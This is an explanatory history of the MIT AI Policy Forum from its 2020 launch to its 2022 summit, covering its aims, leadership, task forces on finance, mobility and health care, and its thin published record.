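# The MIT AI Policy Forum: its founding, structure and record, 2020 to 2022

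## Background: AI principles, MIT's new computing college and its earlier policy work

The MIT AI Policy Forum (the Forum) was a programme at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that tried to turn general AI principles into guidance that governments and companies could use in particular fields. It ran from its announcement on 19 October 2020 to a one-day summit on 28 September 2022.

The MIT Stephen A. Schwarzman College of Computing (the College) convened the Forum when the College was less than a year old. At the launch, MIT's provost and the College's dean told the campus that they wanted to move the global conversation on AI policy "from principles to implementation", according to The Tech's *Schwarzman College of Computing launches AI Policy Forum* (2020). The phrase reflected a view, common by 2020, that the world had plenty of AI principles and little idea how to apply them.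 The College now describes the programme in the past tense on its page *MIT AI Policy Forum*, which lists three events.

### AI principles and the objection to them

AI principles are general statements of what AI systems and their makers should respect, such as privacy, fairness, transparency and accountability. Companies, ministries, professional bodies and campaign groups have written them. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) found 84 such documents, 88% of them released after 2016. Private companies had issued 19 and government agencies 18. The United States and the United Kingdom together accounted for 34, and no African or South American country appeared in its own right.

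Jobin and colleagues sorted the documents' contents under eleven headings. Transparency came up in 73 of the 84 documents, justice and fairness in 68, avoiding harm and responsibility in 60 each, and privacy in 47. No heading appeared in all of them. Documents that endorsed the same principle could also differ on what it required. Under "transparency", some called for developers to disclose source code, while others called for them to disclose how they used data, what a system could not do, or merely that AI was in use. Proposals for audits came mainly from data protection offices and non-profits, and proposals for technical solutions came mostly from companies.

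The number of documents kept growing. A Council of Europe review (2020) covered 116, which again shared generic principles but differed sharply on what to do in practice. *Worldwide AI Ethics* (2022) covered 200. Some of that growth probably reflects wider searches, but "more than a hundred" is a fair estimate for 2020.

The most important set of principles for MIT's purposes was the Recommendation on AI, published in May 2019 by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which then had 36 member countries. *From What to How* (2019) compared it with four other recent sets, including the European Commission's guidelines of April 2019 and the Beijing AI Principles of May 2019, and found an emerging consensus on what ethical AI should aspire to. It called the consensus fragile because each set had gaps and used slightly different words. For instance, the OECD listed "transparency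 and explainability" and "accountability", while the Beijing text put the need for understandable systems under a general instruction to be ethical.

Brent Mittelstadt, of the Oxford Internet Institute, made the best-developed objection in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (2019). The paper noted that AI principles closely resemble the four classic principles of medical ethics, which have a good record, but argued that the medical principles work because the profession has shared aims, established codes and means of enforcement. Doctors share the aim of improving the patient's health and have a duty to put the patient's interest first, whereas developers in a company owe their main duty to shareholders. Medicine also has centuries of professional codes, which doctors and lawmakers revised after particular disasters; the Nuremberg Code of 1947 followed the Nazi experiments on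 prisoners. Its ethics committees and licensing boards apply the principles to individual cases, and people who ignore their rulings face penalties. Mittelstadt argued that AI development has nothing comparable to any of these.

The missing methods matter most for the Forum's story. To apply a principle, someone must first turn it into norms for a field and then into requirements for a particular system. Each step requires a choice that the principle does not settle, because reasonable people disagree about what a word like "fairness" means. Even if every bank and regulator accepts fairness as a principle, a specific rule for a lending model will still need its own defence. Mittelstadt expected the resulting rules to conflict between sectors, and warned that vague wording hides the disagreement until someone tries to build something. There was also a political complaint that companies' declarations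 of principles give policymakers a reason not to regulate.

Mittelstadt granted that AI principles focus public debate and make developers aware of ethical problems. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020), a paper on how companies can audit their own AI systems, made a stronger case for them. It conceded that principles are vague and offer little accountability, but argued that published principles give a company's auditors a standard. Before a system is released, the auditors can ask how it might fail each principle and treat those failures as the risks to examine.

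The two positions overlap. An auditor can check a lending model for fairness only after someone has decided what fairness means in lending, and Mittelstadt found no proven method for deciding that. The AI Policy Forum took on roughly this work. It said that "dozens" of principle documents already existed and called concrete guidance for governments and companies the next step. Such guidance could supply some method, but governments would have to write any duties or penalties into law. Mittelstadt accepted that a principled approach would have succeeded if it led to a regulatory framework with clear duties towards users.

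### The College and its place at MIT

MIT announced the Stephen A. Schwarzman College of Computing on 15 October 2018. MIT News, in *MIT reshapes itself to shape the future*, put the commitment at $1 billion. Stephen Schwarzman, chairman and chief executive of the investment firm Blackstone, gave $350 million of it; MIT had raised another $300 million and still had to find the rest. The money was to pay for a new building, computing resources and an endowment for 50 new faculty posts, according to MIT News' *FAQ on the newly established MIT Stephen A. Schwarzman College of Computing*. The total later rose, and the College's own *MIT Reshapes Itself to Shape the Future* gives it as $1.1 billion, with the same $350 million gift. Other accounts differ because both figures come from MIT; the College now uses the larger one.

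MIT had planned to open its new computing college in September 2019. In February 2019 it named as dean the computer scientist Dan Huttenlocher, who had been running Cornell Tech in New York. He arrived in August. After the dean had held 73 planning meetings with groups on campus, the College released its organisational structure in January 2020 and began work.

MIT has five schools: architecture and planning; engineering; humanities, arts and social sciences; science; and management. It chose the word "college" to signal that the new unit would work across all five. Of the 50 new posts, 25 were to be in the College and 25 were to be "bridge" posts, held jointly with departments elsewhere, so that a political scientist or an economist could belong to both. MIT described the change as its largest since 1950, when it founded the management and humanities schools.

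In the 2018 announcement, MIT promised that the College would host forums for leaders from business, government, academia and journalism to examine where AI was heading and to shape policies on its ethics. In hindsight, this plan resembles the AI Policy Forum.

### The dispute over the donor

The gift also drew criticism on campus. Within ten days of the announcement, students raised MIT's relationship with donors at a meeting covered in The Tech's *Students share opinions on new College of Computing*. In February 2019, The Tech's opinion piece *Celebrating war criminals at MIT's 'ethical' College of Computing*, signed by eighteen students, staff, faculty and alumni, urged MIT to cancel a three-day launch celebration. The signers objected that Schwarzman had advised President Trump, that Blackstone had spent millions against an affordable-housing measure in California, and that Schwarzman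 had hosted the Saudi crown prince after Blackstone received a $20 billion investment from the Saudi government. They also wanted an apology for the speaking invitation to Henry Kissinger, the former secretary of state. More broadly, they argued that a college with these backers and guests could not credibly lead on ethics.

National outlets covered the story, including Bloomberg (Kary, 2019, *Schwarzman College at MIT Spurs Outcry by Students, Faculty*) and the Associated Press (*Group At MIT Wants A Celebration For A New College Canceled*, 2019). About 150 people attended a teach-in during the celebration. Sally Haslanger, an MIT philosopher who had signed the piece, said there that big money was controlling the choice of research questions (EdSurge, 2019). Two days later a protest drew about 150 people at its height, according to an organiser's count in The Tech's *Protesters gather against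 College of Computing celebration* (2019). A petition with 157 signatures demanded that the College refuse defence-industry money and that MIT withdraw the appointment of Huttenlocher, who sat on Amazon's board. Another petition, to remove Schwarzman's name from the College, had 86 signatures when the Yale Daily News reported on it.

MIT's provost, Martin Schmidt, responded in a written statement that Fox News quoted at length. He defended the celebration as a chance for many voices to discuss AI's effects on society, and defended Kissinger's place in it by pointing to an article Kissinger had written on the dangers of AI. When EdSurge asked him about the money, Schmidt said that Schwarzman had been "one of the strongest voices" for building social impact into the College. Blackstone said in a statement that responsible AI should "transcend politics". The celebration went ahead and the College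 kept its name. MIT was already reluctant to cut such ties. Dobush (2019) noted in *MIT Is Dedicating a College to Stephen Schwarzman* that MIT's president had declined earlier that month to end its links with Saudi state bodies after the killing of the journalist Jamal Khashoggi.

Schmidt's answer about Schwarzman's intentions does not address Haslanger's complaint, which was about who gets to set the questions. The complaint has some bearing on the AI Policy Forum because Amy Stursberg, the chief executive of Schwarzman's foundation, later appeared on the Forum's list of its steering committee and leadership group. Her seat gave the donor's side access to the programme, but it does not show that anyone used that access to pick topics or soften conclusions.

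### IPRI and the AI Policy Congress

The policy work itself began elsewhere at MIT, before the College had a dean. The MIT Internet Policy Research Initiative (IPRI) brings computer scientists together with people who write technology policy. Its founding director, Daniel Weitzner, had been a deputy chief technology officer in the Obama White House, where he worked on internet policy and privacy. When IPRI invited people to the Forum's first public event, in a notice that survives as MIT CSAIL's *AI Policy Forum*, it traced the effort back to a conference called the AI Policy Congress. (CSAIL is MIT's Computer Science and Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, where Weitzner is a researcher.)

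IPRI and the Quest for Intelligence, another MIT research programme, held the Congress on 15 January 2019. It had seven panels and 25 speakers, including two former White House chiefs of staff, according to MIT News' *AI, the law, and our future*. IPRI scheduled it alongside a two-day OECD meeting, and OECD experts spent half a day training and testing a neural network under an MIT computer scientist. The OECD's expert group also presented its draft AI principles to the audience, four months before the final Recommendation came out. MIT was therefore close to the drafting of the best-known intergovernmental AI principles, although hosting a presentation is weak evidence that it shaped the text.

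The discussion of health care shows why the organisers came to prefer work on one field at a time. Regina Barzilay, an MIT computer scientist, presented machine-learning research on detecting breast cancer in mammograms, and said that policy could help by opening access to more patient data. Tom Price, a former US health secretary, thought the key was to remove identifying details from the data. MIT researchers in the audience replied that making patient data truly anonymous is nearly impossible. Weitzner then suggested giving up on perfect anonymity and agreeing instead on which uses of the data to permit, a choice that a principle of privacy would not have led to on its own.

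R. David Edelman, who directed IPRI's project on technology, the economy and national security, closed by asking whether general AI rules made sense, given how differently the law treats medicine, criminal justice and transport. IPRI's account of the day, MIT CSAIL's *AI Policy Congress*, called principles a necessary start and said that concrete solutions would need conversations within particular sectors. The Forum's programme followed the same outline 21 months later. MIT wrote both accounts, so they are a good guide to who spoke and about what, but poor evidence of whether any policymaker acted differently afterwards.

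Two of the people involved later took roles in the Forum. Weitzner joined its leadership group and co-chaired its task force on health care. Andrew Wyckoff, the OECD's director for science, technology and innovation, had told the Congress that AI was a "top three" priority for his organisation. He joined the Forum's steering committee.

### The AI Policy for the World Project

In July 2019 MIT brought in Luis Videgaray, a former finance and foreign minister of Mexico with an MIT doctorate in economics, to direct its new AI Policy for the World Project. The College ran the project jointly with the MIT Sloan School of Management. MIT News, in *Visiting lecturer to spearhead project exploring the geopolitics of artificial intelligence*, described it as a year-long study of how rivalry between states affects the development and use of AI. Videgaray complained that the AI strategies of more than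 20 countries overlooked geopolitics. For example, a country that puts few limits on the use of personal data may gain an edge, and others may then drop their own safeguards to keep up. The project was also to consider poorer countries, which would adopt AI with little say in its design.

MIT announced plans for a conference in spring 2020 and a final report with recommendations for governments, businesses and universities. There is less evidence of the project's later activity. The Boston Calendar listed a public conversation with Videgaray at MIT on 19 February 2020, and the Forum's list of people still gave his title as director of the project.

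Some of the project's personnel, though, went directly on to the Forum. Schmidt had presented the project as a first step towards the College's aim of developing frameworks for governments, and Videgaray also held a fellowship at IPRI, which linked the two efforts. He joined the Forum's steering committee and by September 2022 was one of its three co-chairs, according to MIT News' *Q&A*. Simon Johnson, the Sloan economist who was to teach with Videgaray, joined the leadership group.

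### The College's own ethics programme

One of the five working groups that planned the College in 2019 dealt with the social and ethical implications of computing. The College then set up a standing programme, Social and Ethical Responsibilities of Computing, mainly to bring ethics into the teaching of computing across MIT. The programme also publishes case studies, supports research and organises public discussions of technology policy, so its stated remit overlapped with the Forum's.

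The programme and the Forum shared few people. The programme's first associate deans, the historian of science David Kaiser and the roboticist Julie Shah, are not on the Forum's list of its steering committee and leadership group. Neither is Georgia Perakis, a management professor who was associate dean by 2022, although she moderated a conversation with the OECD's secretary-general at that year's summit, according to the agenda in OODA Loop's *From AI Principles to AI Practice at a Global Scale*. Asu Ozdaglar, one of the College's planners, was a closer link. MIT Better World's *Forums Address MIT's Plans to Reshape its Computer Science Education* reported that Ozdaglar had co-chaired the working group on the College's organisational structure. Ozdaglar became a deputy dean of the College and, by 2022, a co-chair of the Forum alongside Videgaray.

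## The October 2020 launch: mission, planned year and leadership

On 19 October 2020, MIT's provost, Martin Schmidt, and the College's dean, Dan Huttenlocher, sent the campus a letter headed "Announcing the AI Policy Forum". In its launch statement, which contained most of the detail, the Forum promised governments and companies a policy framework and tools they could use.

"We are not trying to develop another set of principles around AI," Huttenlocher said in the statement. Several sets already existed, and the Forum would instead give policymakers context and guidelines for a specific field of use. Schmidt added that MIT could not do this alone and would need scientists, technologists, policymakers and business leaders from around the world. MeriTalk, a trade outlet that covers government technology, ran a story two days later, but it was based on MIT's statement and does not independently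 confirm the plan.

The MIT Schwarzman College of Computing now describes the Forum as having worked towards "developing high-level principles", which Huttenlocher had ruled out. This is probably an editing slip, since the Forum's home page has nearly the same wording, except that other organisations develop the principles and the Forum takes the next step.

The launch statement also defined success for the Forum as bridging the gap between the officials who design policy and the people who know the technology, turning agreement on principles into "actionable outcomes", and helping to create deeper trust between humans and machines. The Forum's website at the time set a stricter test, quoted in The Tech, of real impact "as measured by clear action from governments and companies". An outsider could check for such action, for instance by looking for a new rule or company policy that drew on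 the Forum's work. Trust is much harder to check, and the statement gave no baseline for it. More trust in AI is also an improvement only where the systems deserve it. MIT AI Policy Forum's *About* later changed the wording to the trust "of humans in AI technology", which a survey could at least measure, but it does not mention clear action.

### The argument from trade-offs

The MIT AI Policy Forum's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains the reasoning behind the plan. A principle such as privacy is easy to accept on its own but harder to apply when a policy must trade it off against another aim. The Forum's main example was health care, where protecting privacy can make a model less accurate, and lower accuracy can lead to deaths.

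In an example with invented numbers, a hospital treats 10,000 patients a year, and 100 of them develop sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. A model trained on full patient records catches 90 of these cases early. To protect privacy, the hospital could remove exact ages, dates, postcodes and rare diagnoses before training. But some of those details help predict sepsis, and a model trained on the reduced records catches only 84 cases early. If one in three of the missed patients dies but would have survived with early detection, the six extra misses lead to two more deaths a year.

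Stripping the records does protect some patients' privacy. Suppose a thief could identify 500 patients from the full records but only 20 from the stripped ones, and the chance of a theft in any year is one in ten. On average, stripping then spares 48 people a year from exposure, or 24 for each life lost. Neither the principle of privacy nor the principle of avoiding harm specifies how many people must be spared exposure to justify one death.

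Given these numbers, most people would probably keep the full records. But if a bank stripped its customers' data in the same way, with the same loss of accuracy, for a model that predicts who will want a new credit card, it would lose some sales and nobody would die. Sparing 48 people would then seem worth the lost sales. The Forum wanted guidance for one field at a time because the same principle and technique can lead to different sensible answers in different fields.

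In his statement, Schmidt also spoke of finding the "technical tools" and "policy levers" that address a trade-off, which can change the numbers. Suppose the hospital keeps its full records on a closed system, admits only approved researchers, and faces legal penalties if anyone uses the data for another purpose. The model still catches 90 cases. If the chance of theft falls to one in a hundred, an average of five people a year have their data exposed, compared with two under stripped records and ordinary security. The hospital must then weigh two lives against three more exposures and the price of the system, which is a much easier choice. This is close to what Weitzner suggested at the AI Policy Congress. The Forum's home page therefore overstated a little in calling policy trade-offs "inevitable", since some depend on which tools a hospital can afford.

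The Forum's second case was a conflict between explainability and fairness. It said that in some contexts, a model that is easier to explain may classify people less fairly. Lending is a plausible example. A bank might score applicants on three factors so that its staff can tell anyone why they were refused. If one factor is the length of a person's credit history, recent immigrants who pay their bills reliably will score lower. A more complicated model that also used rent payments might rate them as good borrowers, but its decisions would be harder to explain. The Forum also mentioned climate change, because new computing techniques can have a growing carbon footprint. An AI policy can therefore conflict with aims that are not AI principles.

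The Forum asked, "Who decides what is the right choice here, and how?" and left the question to its task forces. It proposed to explain the trade-offs, set out the options and suggest criteria for choosing. That would partly provide the method that Mittelstadt found missing from AI ethics. A health ministry can learn from such analysis that a rule leads to one death for every 24 people it protects, but the ministry must still decide whether that is acceptable.

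### The planned year and how it changed

The launch statement described a "yearlong process". In late 2020 and early 2021 the Forum would set up task forces of technical and policy experts from around the world, each chaired by an MIT researcher. Each task force would work for several months and hold at least one workshop. It would then present a report, as Terri Park, the College's director of communications, told The Tech, and the reports would feed into the AI Policy Framework. A summit on 6–7 May 2021, probably online, would discuss the task forces' progress. A second event, at MIT in autumn 2021, would bring together leaders from different sectors and countries to put the work into practice.

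The schedule was tight. A task force that started in January would have had about four months before the first summit to recruit experts, choose issues and say something useful about a field as large as finance.

The choice of fields changed almost at once. The launch statement named finance and mobility (self-driving cars and other transport) as the first two and promised more during 2021. Park soon gave The Tech a list of five: mobility, finance, health care, climate change and food supply. The Forum then settled on mobility, finance and health care, according to its FAQ, and left each task force to pick specific issues within its field. The narrower list was probably wise, because banks, vehicles and medical products already have regulators who could use the advice, whereas climate change involves almost every ministry. *Update on the College*, a slide presentation from autumn 2021 (Huttenlocher,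 2021), listed social media and insurance as upcoming topics, rather than climate or food.

The summit slipped by well over a year. By spring 2021 the May event had become a "symposium", and IPRI called it a "preview" in its invitation on the MIT CSAIL website. The Forum now promised the summit for later in 2021, but the College's list of the Forum's three events includes none for that autumn. Huttenlocher's autumn slides gave a new date of 20–21 April 2022, and the summit took place on 28 September 2022, as a one-day event. The pandemic may explain part of the delay. MIT described in-person contact on campus as "quite limited" in its provost's report for 2020–21.

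The Forum's original one-year plan became a repeating cycle. According to its home page, the Forum "operates in yearlong cycles", each of which examines a set of topics and ends in a "capstone event" for senior decision-makers. By that description, the first cycle should have ended with a summit in 2021. The only summit took place 23 months after the launch and served as the capstone for two rounds of work.

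The most consequential change was to the AI Policy Framework, the Forum's main planned product. At the launch it was to be "a dynamic assessment tool" that governments could use to gauge progress towards their own AI policy goals and find practices that suited their national priorities. Such a tool would have needed indicators, a way to score them, and someone to keep the scores up to date. The FAQ describes a less demanding product, "a broad analytical toolkit" covering emerging issues in each sector, the available policy levers and the trade-offs decision-makers were likely to face.

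The toolkit fits the trade-off argument better, since scoring "progress" requires someone to have already decided what a country should aim at. It is also less demanding, because a government that uses a checklist of trade-offs can still reach any conclusion it likes, and outsiders can't tell whether the checklist made a difference. In either form, the Framework was slow to arrive. MIT Schwarzman College of Computing's *Impact Report 2020–2021* (2021), published after the first year of work, still said that the Forum "aims to provide" tools and an overarching framework.

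### Who led the Forum, and when

Huttenlocher was the Forum's first documented chair. The launch statement quotes him only as dean, but MIT News' *MIT researchers*, a notice to journalists about the May 2021 symposium, calls him "AIPF chair".

In an interview that the College published on 11 May 2022, MIT News described Aleksander Mądry, Asu Ozdaglar and Luis Videgaray as "co-leading" the Forum. By September 2022 MIT News was calling them co-chairs, probably a new name for the same job. It is unclear whether Huttenlocher gave up the chair, because the Forum's own list of people still shows him as chair.

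The launch statement does not mention Mądry or Videgaray, and neither had a Forum title in the May 2021 notice. They therefore seem to have received their 2022 titles as co-leads sometime in the following year.

Mądry was an MIT professor of computer science at the launch. MIT Schwarzman College of Computing's *Impact Report 2019–2020* (2020) describes his research on making machine-learning models more accurate, more robust against errors and easier for people to interpret, so he knew the technical side of explainability first-hand. He also co-chaired the Forum's task force on finance, probably from late 2020 or early 2021, since it presented its work in May 2021. *Dr. Aleksander Mądry, MIT* (2023), a biography for a hearing in the US House of Representatives, still listed him as a co-lead of the Forum in March 2023.

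Of the three co-leads, only Ozdaglar held a senior post in the College itself. In 2020 Ozdaglar was already its deputy dean and head of electrical engineering and computer science, MIT's largest department.

In September 2020 Videgaray still ran the AI Policy for the World Project, held his IPRI fellowship and was a senior lecturer at Sloan. He brought experience of government, and of financial law in particular. MIT Sloan's *A good AI program must start with good data* mentions the drafting of Mexico's Fintech Law and an earlier career in investment banking. He was already using the Forum's main idea before the Forum existed. The Boston Calendar's *Starr Forum* (2020) lists his public talk that February as "From Principles to Implementation", the same words Schmidt and Huttenlocher used in October.

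Videgaray's place at MIT was in dispute when the Forum began. *Why Luis Videgaray must leave MIT* (2020), an open letter by four recent graduates published in The Tech less than six weeks before the launch, urged MIT to end all three of his appointments. It cited press investigations, lawsuits and an inquiry by Mexico's attorney general into alleged corruption during his political career. The graduates acknowledged that a judge might never find him guilty, but argued that the allegations cast enough doubt on his moral authority to disqualify him from leading research on AI policy and democracy. MIT did not follow their advice, and he still held the Sloan and project posts in September 2022.

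### The steering committee

The Forum's FAQ mentions a steering committee, a leadership group, a planning group and the task forces. The Forum's *People* page lists 22 names under one heading for the steering committee and the leadership group, and marks only Mądry, Weitzner and Johnson as members of the leadership group.

The current version of the list dates from 2022, so it is weak evidence of who sat on the committee at the launch. It links to videos of the 2022 summit and names Melissa Nobles as MIT's chancellor, a post Nobles took up in August 2021. Five of the outside members (Julie Bishop, Martha Minow, Alejandro Poiré, Ngaire Woods and Andrew Wyckoff) were guests at the May 2021 symposium, so their involvement goes back at least that far.

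Seven of the 22 worked at MIT. Ten held posts at other universities, in the United States, Britain, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Kenya and Mexico. The other five were Wyckoff of the OECD; Caroline Freund, a global director at the World Bank; Clyde Vanel, a member of the New York State Assembly; James Manyika, a senior vice president at Google; and Stursberg of the Schwarzman Foundation.

The group was useful for a programme meant to get governments to act. Wyckoff and Freund worked for organisations that advise many governments, and Vanel could put an idea into a state bill. Bishop had been Australia's foreign minister and Poiré Mexico's interior secretary, so they knew what a minister can do with a report. Manyika could explain how a large company builds and sells AI.

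The launch statement promised work with local, national and international officials, but the list includes no regulators and nobody then serving in a national government. Fourteen of the 22 people worked at American institutions and none at a Chinese or EU one, although Videgaray pointed to the EU and China as places where lawmakers were working on AI. Nobody is listed as a representative of patients, borrowers or workers. That is awkward for a programme whose main argument was about trade-offs, because bad trade-offs would harm those groups.

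Two of the seats raise questions of independence. A Google executive held one of them, and so was helping to guide a programme that might recommend rules for Google's products. Google supplies AI models that other companies build on, and in the May 2022 interview Mądry named its language model BERT among the large systems whose spread had implications for policy. He also asked who is responsible when a business outsources the training of its models. Stursberg's seat matters most for finance, which was Schwarzman's business and one of the Forum's three fields. Videgaray also had a tie to Schwarzman. According to the open letter about Videgaray, he presented Schwarzman with Mexico's highest honour for foreigners in November 2018, while he was foreign minister.

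Steering committees often do little more than lend their names, and the Forum could hardly have learned how companies use AI without talking to them. The list of committee members gives their names and posts but not the committee's powers or any rules on conflicts of interest, so an outsider cannot tell whether this committee did more. Ozdaglar said in September 2022 that the Forum did its work "behind the scenes" with small groups and used its larger gatherings to publicise possible solutions. Officials may well speak more freely that way, but the public has no record of who argued for what.

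MIT was aware of the general problem. Eight days after the launch letter, Schmidt and the chair of the faculty reminded the campus of the deadline to comment on two reports, one on how MIT should assess outside engagements and the other on how it should vet gifts.

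## The first year: three task forces and the May 2021 symposium

The Forum left the detailed policy work to its task forces. MIT expected each one to produce results that would "inform concrete public policies", according to MeriTalk (2020), and to help define what universities, companies, civil society and governments should each do. Terri Park told The Tech that the issues would be "specific — or granular — enough" while still being relevant across countries, regions and cities. These two aims conflict to some extent. For example, advice on how a bank should explain a refused loan under American lending law is specific, but it is of little use to a regulator in Nairobi.

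### Finance, mobility and health care

Aleksander Mądry co-chaired the finance task force, but the MIT AI Policy Forum's published list of people does not identify a second co-chair. Mądry researched the reliability of machine learning, so the group needed finance expertise from others. MIT News announced three finance specialists for the May 2021 symposium: Andrew Lo, a finance professor at MIT Sloan; Manuela Veloso, head of AI research at the bank JP Morgan Chase; and Stephanie Lee, who managed emerging-market share investments at BlackRock. MIT also said that faculty examining the systems that new finance companies use would take part.

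These people work on quite different problems. A lending model makes decisions about individuals, who may face discrimination and will want to know why they were refused. A model that picks shares does not make decisions about individuals, and its main risks are that clients lose money or that many funds with similar models sell at the same moment. A duty to explain decisions would help refused borrowers but do little about simultaneous selling. MIT's announcement does not make clear which problem the task force chose.

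R. David Edelman, who had asked at the AI Policy Congress whether general AI rules made sense, co-chaired the mobility task force. The speaker list in MIT AI Policy Forum's *AI Policy Forum Symposium 2022* gives him that title but again names no other co-chair. The task force seems to have concentrated on self-driving vehicles, judging by the three transport guests at the symposium. Darran Anderson was director of strategy and innovation at the Texas Department of Transportation. Laura Major was chief technology officer of Motional, which develops self-driving cars. Nat Beuse, formerly the head safety regulator for autonomous vehicles at the US Department of Transportation, had moved to Aurora, another self-driving company.

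This was a sensible group for an American policy problem, because Anderson and Beuse knew both the federal and the state sides of regulating cars. The federal government sets safety standards for vehicles, while the states license drivers and make the rules of the road. The software in a self-driving car is part of the vehicle and also does the driving, so both levels of government have a claim to decide whether it drives well enough.

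The Forum named both chairs of the health care task force, Regina Barzilay and Daniel Weitzner, and described its remit in MIT AI Policy Forum's *AI Policy for Healthcare*. The task force was to study four areas:

- equity
- data access and privacy
- safety and reliability
- immunology and global health surveillance

The chairs' views complemented each other. Barzilay had argued at the AI Policy Congress for opening up more patient data, and Weitzner had suggested agreeing on which uses of the data to permit.

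The areas also affect each other. Suppose a hospital trains a cancer model mostly on white patients, and the model misses more tumours in black patients. The obvious remedy is to collect more records from black patients, but that asks the people the model served worst to give up more of their privacy. A single task force could at least consider both accuracy and privacy. Global health surveillance, the tracking of disease across populations, is harder for a task force to influence because governments control much of the data and would have to agree to share it. The topic was probably included because of Covid-19, since the Forum was setting up its task forces in the first winter of the pandemic.

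The four areas were far too broad to be "granular". They would have been a reasonable starting list, but a health ministry would need something much narrower, such as the tests a hospital should run before using a diagnostic model on a new group of patients.

### What happened at the symposium

The Forum held its first public event online on 6 and 7 May 2021, in two half-day sessions. MIT CSAIL said in its invitation that speakers would present and debate the work of the three task forces. MIT told journalists to expect "initial policy recommendations".

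Neither MIT's announcement nor the press coverage includes those recommendations. GovTech's *From Principle to Practice* (2021), apparently the only press account of what people said, quotes two speakers on the general problem and reports no proposal from any task force. MIT put recordings of the panels online, so the proposals were public, but an official who wanted to use them would have had to get them from the video.

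MIT had promised that state and federal regulators and advocates would take part. Of the ten outside guests named in advance, Anderson was the only serving American official, and nobody represented patients, borrowers or road users. Three guests worked in transport and two in finance. The other five, including Andrew Wyckoff of the OECD, were policy and academic figures who also sat on the Forum's steering committee. None of the ten worked in health care, so only MIT's own researchers were announced for that field. The names come from a notice to journalists, which tends to list the best-known people, so others may well have spoken.

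Julie Bishop, the former Australian foreign minister, began with the wording of the principles, according to GovTech. One principle is that AI should benefit individuals, society and the environment. Bishop said that these benefits would sometimes conflict and that people would disagree about how to measure and share them. A cheap self-driving taxi, for instance, is good for its passengers but may draw them away from buses and add to traffic.

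Luis Videgaray argued that even governments with identical principles should adopt different policies. For example, he said, a country with few doctors, where many patients would otherwise get no diagnosis, might reasonably accept more errors from a diagnostic tool than a country with plenty of doctors.

This argument has a less obvious consequence for privacy. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a tool finds 80 of every 100 cases of a disease, and that stronger privacy protection would cut this to 75. In a city where a doctor also examines every patient and catches nine in ten of the cases the tool misses, the protection would lead to about half a case more being missed per hundred. In a district with no doctor, all five would be missed. The district should still want the weaker tool if the alternative is nothing, since finding 75 cases is far better than finding none. But it has more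 reason than the city to refuse the extra privacy protection. A shortage of doctors is therefore a reason to tolerate an inaccurate tool, but also a reason not to make it less accurate for the sake of privacy.

Bishop was more worried about countries setting their own rules. Companies under strict rules could lose business to rivals elsewhere, and some might move to countries with the weakest rules. Bishop concluded that standards would work only if every country adopted them, and offered the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons as an example of countries agreeing to limit a technology, though with imperfect compliance. An AI agreement would also require governments to be open about their covert and military uses of AI, which Bishop admitted would be difficult. The nuclear comparison is limited because anyone who has a model's files can copy them, whereas inspectors can measure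 a stock of uranium.

Videgaray's and Bishop's positions are hard to combine. Companies bear the cost of particular rules, so even if every country endorses the same principles, a company can still move to the country with the weakest rules. OECD members endorsed common principles in 2019, but Bishop's worry remained.

But the danger is smaller in the Forum's three fields than in AI generally. A car has to meet the rules of the country where it is driven, and a hospital has to follow its own country's law wherever it bought its software. Moving abroad helps a company mainly while it is building the product. For example, it could train a model on patient records in a country with weak privacy law, then sell the model in a country with strict privacy law. An international agreement on the source of training data would address that case and still let each country decide how much accuracy to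 give up for privacy.

### Separate policies for separate uses

MIT told journalists that there was "unlikely to be any singular national AI policy", and that governments would instead make policies for the distinct ways people encounter AI. It based the symposium on this prediction, which also justified having three task forces rather than one.

The prediction was reasonable for the United States, where separate agencies already regulated cars, banks and medical devices. But on 21 April 2021, fifteen days before the symposium, the European Commission had proposed one AI law covering most sectors, which the EU adopted in 2024. That law still sets different duties for different uses. A company whose model scores people for credit must do far more to comply than one that makes a spam filter, and the law leaves self-driving cars largely to existing vehicle safety rules. Because the law depends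 on a good deal of work on particular fields, the task forces' approach could have been useful in Europe too.

A better argument against relying on separate policies alone is that different sectors may share a supplier. If a bank and a hospital buy models from the same company, a fault in its methods could affect both. The bank's regulator might find the fault, but a purely sectoral system doesn't guarantee that the hospital's regulator will hear of it. Common rules on testing would help, but three task forces working on their own fields might each miss the need for them.

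### A trace of use in an MIT classroom

The clearest use of the symposium was in an MIT course called Foundations of Internet Policy. MIT's *Week 6* (2021), the plan for a class on 14 October 2021, assigned a video of the mobility task force's panel, along with readings: the OECD's AI principles, a White House memo on regulating AI and the US Department of Transportation's policy on automated driving. Mądry gave a guest lecture on "broken" AI, and Videgaray gave one on AI policy around the world.

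The students then played officials at three agencies within the Department of Transportation, each with a real company's product to consider:

| Agency | Product |
|---|---|
| National Highway Traffic Safety Administration | Nuro's small delivery vehicle, which carries no passengers |
| Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration | TuSimple's self-driving long-distance lorry |
| Federal Aviation Administration | Wing's delivery drone |

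Each group could approve the product, approve it with conditions, allow testing only, or reject it for now. Students had to consider safety, economic growth, convenience, inequality and jobs, and give reasons based on the public interest.

This was good practice in what the Forum wanted governments to do. The products all deliver goods without a human driver or pilot, but their trade-offs differ. A small delivery vehicle has no occupants to protect, so its designers can prioritize pedestrians. A lorry on a motorway can do much more damage in a crash, and it threatens the jobs of long-distance drivers. A drone exposes people to noise even if they haven't ordered anything. A single policy on "AI in transport" would have to be vague to cover all three.

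The class is weak evidence of influence. It took place at MIT, two of the Forum's own people were guest lecturers, and the plan does not credit the task force with designing the exercise. There is even less evidence from outside MIT. In September 2022 the trade outlet OODA Loop said it planned to build some of the Forum's "frameworks and recommendations" into its own research. No known government rule or company policy credits the first year's work.

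### The first year against its plan

The May symposium took place on the dates MIT had announced at the launch, an achievement given the tight schedule and the pandemic. But it was smaller than planned, with two half-days of discussion and findings that MIT called preliminary. The MIT Schwarzman College of Computing lists no follow-on event that autumn.

The College lists one event for 6 and 7 May 2021, but OODA Loop's 2022 list of the Forum's resources has separate entries for a "Summit 2021" and a "Symposium 2021" on those dates. The summit entry starts in the past tense and then says that an event in autumn 2021 "will bring together" leaders from many countries. Somebody had evidently updated only the first sentence of the original announcement.

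The largest gap in the record is the Forum's written results. Searches for its work turn up no published copy of a task force report or of the AI Policy Framework. The day after the September 2022 summit, nearly two years after the launch, OODA Loop listed only videos and event pages as resources.

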